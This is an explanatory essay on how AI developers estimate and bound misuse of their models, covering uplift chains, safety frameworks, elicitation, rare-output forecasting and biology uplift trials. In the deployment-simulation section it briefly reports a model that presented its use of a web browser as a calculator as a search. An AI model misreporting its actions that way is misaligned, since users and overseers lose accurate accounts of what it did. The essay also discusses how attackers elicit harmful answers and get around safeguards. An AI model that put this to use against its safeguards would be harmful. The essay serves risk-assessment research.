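# Can AI developers predict or bound the misuse of their models? The evidence, and how safety frameworks treat uncertainty about abuse

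## What it means to predict or bound misuse

General-purpose AI models can write text and code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, which also makes them useful to people who mean harm. Misuse occurs when a person or group uses a model to cause harm that its developer forbids. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, treats misuse as one of three families of risk, alongside malfunctions and effects on society. Some kinds of misuse are already familiar, such as fraud, blackmail and help with cyberattacks. Governments worry about other kinds, especially the making of biological weapons, mainly because a single success could do great harm.

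The companies that build the most capable models have to judge, before each release, how people might abuse them. Most of these companies publish a policy for making these judgements, called a safety framework, and acknowledge that the judgements are uncertain. How serious that uncertainty is depends on what a developer claims to know. Predicting which crimes people will commit with a model is much harder than showing that there is a limit on how much the model can contribute to them.

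Misuse here means only deliberate acts, so a patient harmed by trusting a wrong medical answer has not misused the model. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers only deliberate harm, specifically to public safety or national security, and leaves accidents to other documents.

### From intent to harm

A sales team's persuasive email to a customer can be nearly identical to a fraudster's email asking a clerk to pay a false invoice. *AI safety is not a model property* builds its argument on cases like this. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or file. The malicious part is usually the linked page or the attachment, which the model that wrote the text has no access to. A developer therefore could not make its model refuse every phishing email without making it refuse to write emails.

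Before such an email does any damage, somebody must want to commit the fraud, must go ahead and try, and must succeed. The expected harm in a year is then a product:

people with intent × share who try × chance of success × damage per success

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use almost the same chain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Their four factors are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They estimate the chain for attackers with little or no AI and for attackers who have a given model, then compare the results.

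As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people in a small country would be willing to commit invoice fraud. In a year without AI models, 200 of them try once each, and 5 percent succeed. Those ten frauds, at $20,000 each, cause $200,000 of damage. Now suppose a new model is released with no safeguards. It makes the fraudulent emails better, so 8 percent of attempts succeed, and easier to write, so 250 people try. The result is twenty frauds and $400,000 of damage.

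Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In this example, a careful trial would find that the chance of success rose by a factor of 1.6. But the harm doubled, because fifty more people also decided to try, and a trial with recruited volunteers cannot count them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study on cyberattacks, calls a better chance of success "efficacy uplift" and an increase in attacks "volume uplift". It adds "target uplift", the ability to go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. If the model also helped the fraudsters pass off invoices of $40,000, the damage would double again with no change in the number of frauds.

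A developer can assess some of these links far better than others. It can measure how much the model adds to the chance of success by giving tasks to the model alone or to people working with and without it. Even this measurement is indirect where the danger is greatest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives three reasons in its *Risk Report* (2026) why it is hard to tell from strong results on biology tests how useful a model would be to an attacker. Nobody knows much about who the attackers would be or how skilled they are. Experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. The tests also have to use safe proxy tasks in place of work too dangerous to try.

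Developers can partly control access to a model. They decide whether the public, a few vetted customers or nobody outside the company can use it, and they can add safeguards, meaning any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests or checking accounts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) accounts for the conditions of release with a multiplier, which it applies to each route from model to harm before summing the routes. Developers have much less control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because they can neither monitor it nor recall it.

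The developer can't observe most of the remaining links. It does not know how many people in the country are tempted by fraud, whether the victim's mail filter will catch the message, whether the clerk will telephone to check the invoice, or whether the bank can reverse the payment. NIST notes that causing harm often takes a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with, and that existing barriers, such as controls on dangerous materials, may matter more than the model does. For chemical and biological weapons, it says that developers can assess what a model can do, while government agencies hold the information on threat actors and past incidents, some of it secret, so no single party has all the numbers needed to calculate the product.

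Developers catch some misuse in progress, which gives them some evidence of users' intent, but the cases they publish don't show how much misuse occurs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted over nine months in seven areas, including scams and fraud, and presents the cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than as typical. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-assisted fraud and similar crimes was still limited, so the total is unknown even for these everyday kinds of misuse.

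### Prediction, bound and ranking

A *prediction* is a claim about which abuse will occur and how often, such as "Next year there will be about twenty invoice frauds, mostly against small firms." To make one, a forecaster needs a usable estimate of every link, including how many people will attempt it. Events can prove such a claim wrong, which is much harder with a forecast that misuse will grow "significantly". Murray and colleagues argue for numbers for this reason. If a model of the risk implies ten times the usual damage and no such rise appears in the yearly figures, its makers know they have something to fix.

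A *bound* is an upper limit on the probability or size of harm, given with a stated level of confidence. "We are 95 percent sure there will be no more than forty frauds" is a bound, and someone can state it without knowing which frauds will happen or exactly how many. Aviation has long used bounds. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which aircraft will fail.

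Bounds attract developers because the chain is a product, so one very small factor can keep the total small. If a model gives no real help with a step that an attacker cannot skip, it adds little harm, whatever the attacker's motives. NIST therefore treats failure on one necessary step, or on a task clearly easier than the dangerous one, as good evidence that the model would fail at the whole task. This reasoning still requires an assumption about the number of attempts. At a success rate of one in a thousand, if automation raised the number of attempts from 250 to 100,000 a year, the expected number of frauds would rise from less than one to a hundred a year.

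A model that passes the same easy tests may still fail at the hard task, so its developer can neither bound nor predict misuse from the results. Anthropic (2026) described being in this position with biology in a post on its revised safety policy. It wrote that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. It called this a "zone of ambiguity".

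Past experience can also provide a bound. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the estimate of that risk can be. One might hesitate to rely heavily on any such record, because it comes from years when attackers had weaker models or none. Applying the limit to future years assumes that newer models change little, which is the point in dispute.

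What a bound rules out also depends on the quantity it limits. A bound on *expected* damage still allows a terrible year. If each year carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is a thousand deaths a year, although almost every year would pass with none. A decade without such an attack would tell us very little about whether that estimate was right.

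A *ranking* is the claim that one model is riskier than another. It is the easiest of these claims to support, since it takes only the same test run on both models under the same conditions. NIST recommends treating many test results as comparisons between models, because the tests resemble real misuse too loosely for a score to mean much by itself. A ranking doesn't show how risky either model is, so both could be harmless or both dangerous.

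Developers can also judge a new model by comparing it with an older one. If the older model has been widely available and people have done little harm with it, then a new model that ranks below it in every relevant ability, under similar conditions of access, will probably add little harm too. Anthropic uses this kind of comparison cautiously, to decide which models need stronger safeguards. After it put such safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it required them for every later model of similar or greater general ability, which it assesses with automated tests, according to its February report. This rule doesn't establish how dangerous Opus 4 was in the first place, and the company says it remains significantly uncertain about that.

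### Marginal, absolute and residual risk

Even after filling in the chain, a developer has to choose what to compare the result with. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. *Absolute risk* is the total risk from AI if every developer had similar models and practices. *Residual risk* is what remains after safeguards. In the invented country, where rival companies now sell their models too, these figures could differ widely.

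| Situation | Successful frauds a year |
|---|---|
| No AI models at all | 10 |
| Rivals' models only | 18 |
| Rivals' models and the new one, without safeguards | 20 |
| Rivals' models and the new one, with safeguards | 19 |
| Every developer has a model like the new one, without safeguards | 20 |
| Every developer has a model like the new one, with its safeguards | 14 |

Without safeguards, the new model adds two frauds a year to the eighteen that would happen anyway. With safeguards it adds one, which is its residual marginal risk. The absolute figure is measured against the ten frauds a year in a country without AI. An industry of such models would add ten more if no developer had safeguards, but four if all of them did, because fraudsters would have no weaker product to turn to. The developer can therefore truthfully say that its model adds one fraud a year or that an industry of models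 like it would add four, depending on the baseline.

It makes sense to consider marginal risk because there is little point in withholding a tool if an equally good one is easy to get. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a six-part procedure for estimating it: name the threat, establish the existing risk and the existing defences, look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, ask how easily new defences could meet it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. *AI safety is not a model property* reports that its authors and their collaborators used this procedure and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically and substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and does not carry over to today's.

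The weakness of this measure is that it changes when other companies release models. If the rivals' models alone led to twenty frauds, the new model would add nothing, even if it were unchanged. A series of releases could also add a great deal in total even if each added almost nothing to the one before. A fixed baseline avoids this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes extracts from two frameworks that use one. For help with biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI.

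Anthropic reports both kinds of risk. Its August 2026 risk report still includes both, and the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed that choice in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company used to promise that it would reduce the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, but it gave up that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

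### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does about them. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Its central commitment was that if a model reached a capability threshold, meaning a certain level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, the company would put stricter safeguards in place against misuse and theft of the model. The conditional form let a company commit in advance to dealing with dangers that did not yet exist, without having to forecast when they would arrive.

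Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are among the most common dangers they cover.

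Developers first adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now require them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a framework, and New York's RAISE Act also requires one. In the European Union, signatories to the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act commit to defining risk tiers in measurable terms.

Murray and colleagues object that the thresholds in these policies measure ability, which is only the source of a risk, and leave out who the attackers are, whom they target and how the harm would happen. The "if" covers the one link in the chain that a developer can test. That can be enough while a model clearly falls short of the threshold, because the missing ability limits the harm by itself. Once the model may have crossed the threshold, the developer's case has to rest on the safeguards and on people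 it knows little about.

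## Why misuse of general-purpose models is hard to predict in principle

Several arguments suggest that developers would learn less about their attackers than one might expect from testing their models harder and keeping longer records of abuse, even with an unlimited budget. Some of these arguments imply only that forecasts of misuse will be inaccurate, while others, if correct, imply that there is nothing to base a forecast on.

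### What a failed test shows

When a model completes a task in testing, it can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that it failed under the conditions tried. Tests can therefore set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to check that they brought out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) build much of their case on this difference in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

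Elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do, can greatly raise its measured performance. On a benchmark of hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71 percent of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts. A developer who had measured 5 percent and doubled it as a safety margin would still have underestimated the first-attempt rate by a factor of seven.

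Scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) keep improving after a model's release, so the model can become more useful to an attacker even if its developer changes nothing. The developer can repeat its tests after release. If the results get worse, it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

Testers can also underestimate a model's ability by stopping a test too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to twelve models on seven benchmarks with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. On very hard mathematics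 problems, increasing the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised the average score by about 12 percentage points. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate ability by more with each generation. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, deliberately used simple methods and describe even these results as a lower bound.

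Developers also may not want to find the limit of how their models can be misused. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that a company that built the best possible hacking system around its own model might discover a kind of misuse it couldn't prevent, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

A permanent upper bound on a model's ability therefore looks out of reach, but a developer worried about misuse needs less than that. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, testers have to consider only the abilities that people can draw out of a model. If testers are better at this than every attacker, their failure to draw out an ability is good evidence that attackers would fail too. Testers can have advantages such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, the freedom to fine-tune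 it, and more computing power. They lose most of these advantages if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a hostile state, and that the tests of late 2024 probably missed important threats. A bound of this kind therefore has to name the attacker and the period, as in "No amateur could get this from the model within the next year."

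Such a bound is most convincing when the model falls far short of the dangerous task. McFadyen and colleagues also used a simulated attack on a computer network, with 32 steps and a cap of 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five models they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving before it reached the cap, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. If a model gets stuck on early steps despite expert help and a huge budget, it probably gives an amateur little uplift on the later ones. The researchers warn that a plateau may reflect the method of testing as well as the model, and GPT-4 Turbo's 5 percent might have looked like a plateau too. The margin therefore matters, because a model that fails at easy tasks could improve a good deal with better scaffolding and still be harmless, while one that narrowly misses the hard tasks could not.

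Forecasting what the next model will be able to do is harder still. Developers look for precursor abilities, easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and treat their absence as a sign that it is safe to continue. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous skill may follow the easier one too soon for the next round of tests to catch it, or that a single improvement in training may produce both at once. This is a serious objection to long-range forecasts, but it matters less for misuse than for accidents during development, because a developer surprised by a finished model can still test it thoroughly and decide not to release it.

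### Intent and context

Even a developer who knew everything a model could do would not know what its users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the harm from phishing emails depends on circumstances hidden from the model, and they extend this point to biology. Most of the questions an attacker would need to ask are about biology in general, so developers could rule out helping one only by making the model refuse all bioengineering requests. On disinformation, they cite research which found that true but misleading posts contributed fifty times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false posts did. A propagandist could therefore ask a model only for accurate news summaries and add the misleading part separately.

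The rarity of misuse is usually discussed as a problem for safeguards, but it also limits what a developer can learn by counting flagged questions. Take a hypothetical company that receives ten million questions about biology in a year, a hundred of them from people planning harm. Its filter flags 99 percent of the harmful questions and only 1 percent of the others, which would be excellent if the two kinds of question look much alike. It flags about 100,100 questions, of which 99 are harmful. It would have flagged about 100,000 if none had been harmful. That difference is too small for the company to tell whether it received a hundred harmful questions or none.

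*AI safety is not a model property* itself makes an exception for content, such as sexual images of children, that is harmful regardless of who asks for it or why. A developer can count such outputs directly. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, goes further and argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, so blanket rules against either are unhelpful. An account's history of hundreds of requests also gives an investigator much more evidence than a single request, and if an attack follows, that is evidence of what the user intended. The argument that safety is not a model property is therefore strong against predicting misuse from model tests or single requests, but weaker against a forecaster who can follow accounts over time, or who starts from police and bank records of a crime and asks how a new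 model will change them.

Physical obstacles can also limit the harm, which makes it possible to bound a model's uplift without knowing users' motives. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information was never the hard part of making a biological weapon. The attacker also has to obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the result. If half of all would-be attackers could find the information they need without a model, a perfect source of information could at most double the share who succeed, because the other steps would be as hard as before.

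But this bound holds only if the model leaves the other steps unchanged, and the essay concedes that AI could help with those too. Finding out how much it helps takes experiments, such as controlled trials in real laboratories. The bound also doesn't apply to fraud or hacking, where an attacker may be able to do everything on a computer.

People who want to misuse a model adapt to its safeguards, which *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes as an ongoing arms race. They can also switch to open-weight models or divide the work among several models. A rate of misuse measured last year therefore reflects the safeguards and alternatives that existed then. If a developer blocks one kind of request and such requests become less frequent, the attackers may have given up, or they may have moved somewhere the developer can't see.

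### Catastrophes and the missing record

Insurers can price car insurance without knowing who will crash because there are many accidents every year and the rate changes slowly. Forecasters could estimate the rate of common kinds of misuse in much the same way if someone kept good records. But no AI-assisted attack has killed thousands of people, so they would have no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood of one.

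An empty record does provide some evidence, and it is easy to calculate how much. Suppose attacks occur independently of each other, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then e^(−*rT*). The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent, because at any higher rate so long a quiet period would be even more surprising:

e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

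After three years without an attack, the upper limit on the estimated rate is one attack a year. Lowering that limit to a 1 percent chance a year would take 300 years without an attack.

The formula also assumes that people detect every attack. If they detect only a share *d* of attacks, the expected number of detected attacks is *rdT*, and the limit rises to 3/(*dT*). People would almost certainly notice an attack that killed thousands, but investigators might never learn that the attackers had used a model, and the attack would then count as undetected. The share detected could be very low for failed attempts.

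| Quiet years | Limit if all attacks are detected | If half are detected | If one in ten is detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 a year | 2 a year | 10 a year |
| 10 | 0.3 a year | 0.6 a year | 3 a year |
| 30 | 0.1 a year | 0.2 a year | 1 a year |
| 300 | 0.01 a year | 0.02 a year | 0.1 a year |

These limits are so loose that even a disastrous attack would change them little. If every attack were detected, a single attack in the first three years would raise the limit from 1 attack a year to about 1.6.

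A constant rate is also a generous assumption when the models keep improving. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year. The latest year then counts in full as evidence, the year before it counts half, the one before that a quarter, and so on. However far back the attack-free record goes, it never adds up to more than two years' worth of evidence, so the limit can't fall below 1.5 attacks for the latest year or 3 for the coming year. Waiting longer doesn't lower these limits, because each doubling of the rate halves the weight of all the earlier years.

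The record from before AI can help bound the present rate of attacks, but only with a bound on how much models increase that rate. If there had been fifty years without an attack before the first capable models, the upper limit for that period would be 0.06 attacks a year. If developers could also show that models multiply the rate by five at most, the upper limit for the present would be 0.3 a year. This is a sensible way to use history, but the factor of five combines how much models improve an attacker's chances with how many more people try, and the earlier years contain no information about either.

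Expert judgement can only partly make up for the shortage of cases. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calculates average yearly harm from judgements about separate risk factors. It acknowledges that people find it hard to judge the likelihood and size of extreme events intuitively, and suggests modelling those events separately. That would probably make the estimates more accurate, but the people building the separate model would face the same shortage of cases.

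### From small tests to rare outputs

A popular model answers millions of requests for every serious crime anyone commits with it, so there is far more data on its outputs than on catastrophes. The same formula applies, with requests in place of years. If a model answers 1,000 test requests harmlessly, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. At a million similar requests a day, that would allow 3,000 harmful answers daily. A million harmless test answers would lower the limit to about 3 in a million, but it would take a million tests for each kind of harm and each new model.

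*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. A model's answers are partly random, so the same request can be refused many times in a row and then produce a harmful answer. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, therefore estimate the *probability* that a request will produce harm, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether it did. Two requests that were both refused may have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. In a large deployment, most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the researchers try to predict how high these will be.

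They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and look at *S*(ψ), the share of requests that score above ψ. The theory of extreme values, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls in a nearly straight line at the top end:

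log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten scores. Among *n* requests, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share 1/*n* of requests exceeds. Setting *S* equal to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives the forecast, which they then turn back into a probability:

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p* = e^(−e^(−*Q*(*n*)))

Here is a simplified example with two points instead of ten. Suppose the test contains 1,000 requests. The most dangerous request in a hundred has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a one-in-ten-thousand (10⁻⁴) chance. A tenfold increase in requests has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests should therefore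 produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, even though nobody saw a harmful answer in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 and compared them with measurements on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about fifty, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

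Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, because that is quick to calculate. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that marked useful instructions. The forecasts in that check were more accurate, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that low probabilities of this kind are common, at least in small open-weight models. They sent 313 harmful requests to five such models, without jailbreaks. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. One of the Llama models looked safer than a Qwen model on single answers but less safe after 1,000 answers to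 each request. The researchers also showed how to estimate these probabilities with a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of samples, and how to use the estimates to forecast the risk of harmful answers to new requests. But harmless changes in wording could shift a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

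All such forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They draw both sets of requests from the same source, and their simulated attackers do not change their approach when they fail. They leave tests of less predictable users to future work. They also extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, while the largest services receive billions of requests a day.

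The straight line is an assumption too. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that several familiar distributions, including the normal bell curve, don't have tails of the required shape. It adds that the forecast may be far too low if some kind of task is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. Suppose one request in 50,000 uses a new and effective trick. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98 percent chance of containing no such request, in which case the line will be fitted only to other kinds, but a million requests after release will contain about twenty.

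Better statistics can't remove this dependence on the choice of requests. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour with as few as 200 trials by generating requests from an exactly defined random process. They studied wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long answers, rather than misuse. The probabilities changed substantially when they changed the process that generated the requests. They advise readers to treat the results as a common standard for comparing models rather than as estimates of what happens in real use.

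Developers can get realistic requests by reusing real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release they checked their forecasts against real traffic, which is rare in this field. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including both forbidden content, such as sexual material, and the model's own faults, such as deceiving the user about its tools. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes the same project, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 35 times in 100,000, and the team had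 predicted fewer than two. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can probably fix.

Forecasts work fairly well for common behaviour. Overall, the simulation did no better than the simplest method, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. But it did better than that method on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed a lot, which are the ones developers most need to know about.

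The method is much less useful for rare and deliberate abuse. OpenAI says it works only for behaviour that occurs at least once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI's sample also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, software that connects directly to the model, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It would therefore quite likely miss a cautious criminal.

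### Which forecasts remain possible

Common misuse, such as invoice fraud, is difficult but possible to forecast. Testers may underrate a new model, and fraudsters may change their methods, but the effects of both appear in the next year's losses, and the forecaster can then correct for them. By the lower-bound argument, testers are also more likely to underestimate a model's ability than to overestimate it, since better elicitation usually reveals more ability. The forecaster cannot predict losses from the model alone, because most of the steps between a request and a loss happen outside it. The forecast also needs data from banks, the police and victims.

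Developers can't estimate the rate of catastrophic misuse from past cases, because there are none, and by the time there were enough, the forecast would have come too late. Ordinary traffic is a poor basis for extrapolation, because an attacker capable of mass murder is unlikely to behave like ordinary users. Any figure for the yearly chance of such an attack therefore has to rest on assumptions about the attackers, so it would be misleading to describe the problem as only a wide margin of error.

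Despite all of these arguments, a developer can still bound misuse if the attacker needs something that neither the model nor any other source can provide. The bound applies to a specified kind of attacker for a limited time, and it becomes harder to defend as models improve. Once a model can help with every step, the developer has to find out how much it helps by having people attempt those steps with it.

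## Controlled trials and expert tests of dangerous capabilities

An uplift trial uses the design of a randomized medical trial to measure how much a model would help an attacker. Researchers recruit volunteers who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to two groups, so that any initial difference in skill between the groups is due to chance. The control group can use the internet, while the other group can also use the model, usually with its safeguards removed to learn what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed. Everyone attempts the same proxy task, and experts grade the results without knowing who had the model.

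Researchers report the result as a ratio or a difference. If 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 15 of another 100 succeed with it, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 5 percentage points. Researchers can multiply the ratio by the other factors in an estimate of expected harm, but it doesn't show how common success is. A rise from 1 to 3 percent and a rise from 30 to 90 percent both give a ratio of 3.

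Luck also affects the result. In this example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.2, so the result of a 200-person trial would be consistent with a model that slightly hindered its users and with one that tripled their success. A developer looking for a bound should care more about the upper end of the interval than about whether the result is statistically significant (too large to put down to luck), which is what news reports usually focus on.

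### Trials of written plans

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind for Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Each group had eight to ten members, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In the system card for Opus 4, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic reported average scores of 63 percent (± 13) with Opus 4 and 25 percent for the controls, a ratio of 2.53. The ratio for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70. Opus 4 was below the company's threshold of 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

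The result was too close to the threshold to be a firm basis for a decision. Even if the controls' 25 percent were exact, a margin of 13 points would allow a ratio from 2.0 to 3.0, which includes the threshold of 2.8. An average score of 70 percent, only seven points higher, would have reached it. A score of 63 percent also does not mean a 63 percent chance of success, because a single critical failure can ruin an otherwise good plan. Participants with Opus 4 made substantially fewer critical failures than the controls, which is probably more informative than the ratio. Anthropic notes that a similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, and attributes the change to better models.

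Novices also do much better with models on other tasks that they can complete at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and novices with models beat those experts on three. But the commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was still low, at roughly 5 percent without models and 17 percent with them.

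Models alone often did better than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, novices with models scored 28 percent and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A trial with novices therefore also measures how well they use the model, and its result could rise just because people learn to ask better questions.

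By 2026 Anthropic was also running written trials with more skilled people. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group of users in April, it asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus in 16 hours. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the Mythos Preview average was well above 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable.

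An earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 critical failures. The newer model was probably not less helpful. Participants in the earlier trial had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, and with ten people in a group, a gap of one failure could be due to chance alone. The improvement from 6.6 to 4.3 deserves some of the same caution.

In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model, and they judged the results similar to those with earlier models.

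### A trial in the laboratory

Carrying out a plan takes practical skill, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how novices performed in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, worked there for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

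The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team registered its main question before the trial began and its analysis plan before learning who was in which group, so it could not choose a measure to suit the results.

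The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate.

The team had designed the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the controls and 40 percent of the model group would succeed. So few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised it to about 17 percent.

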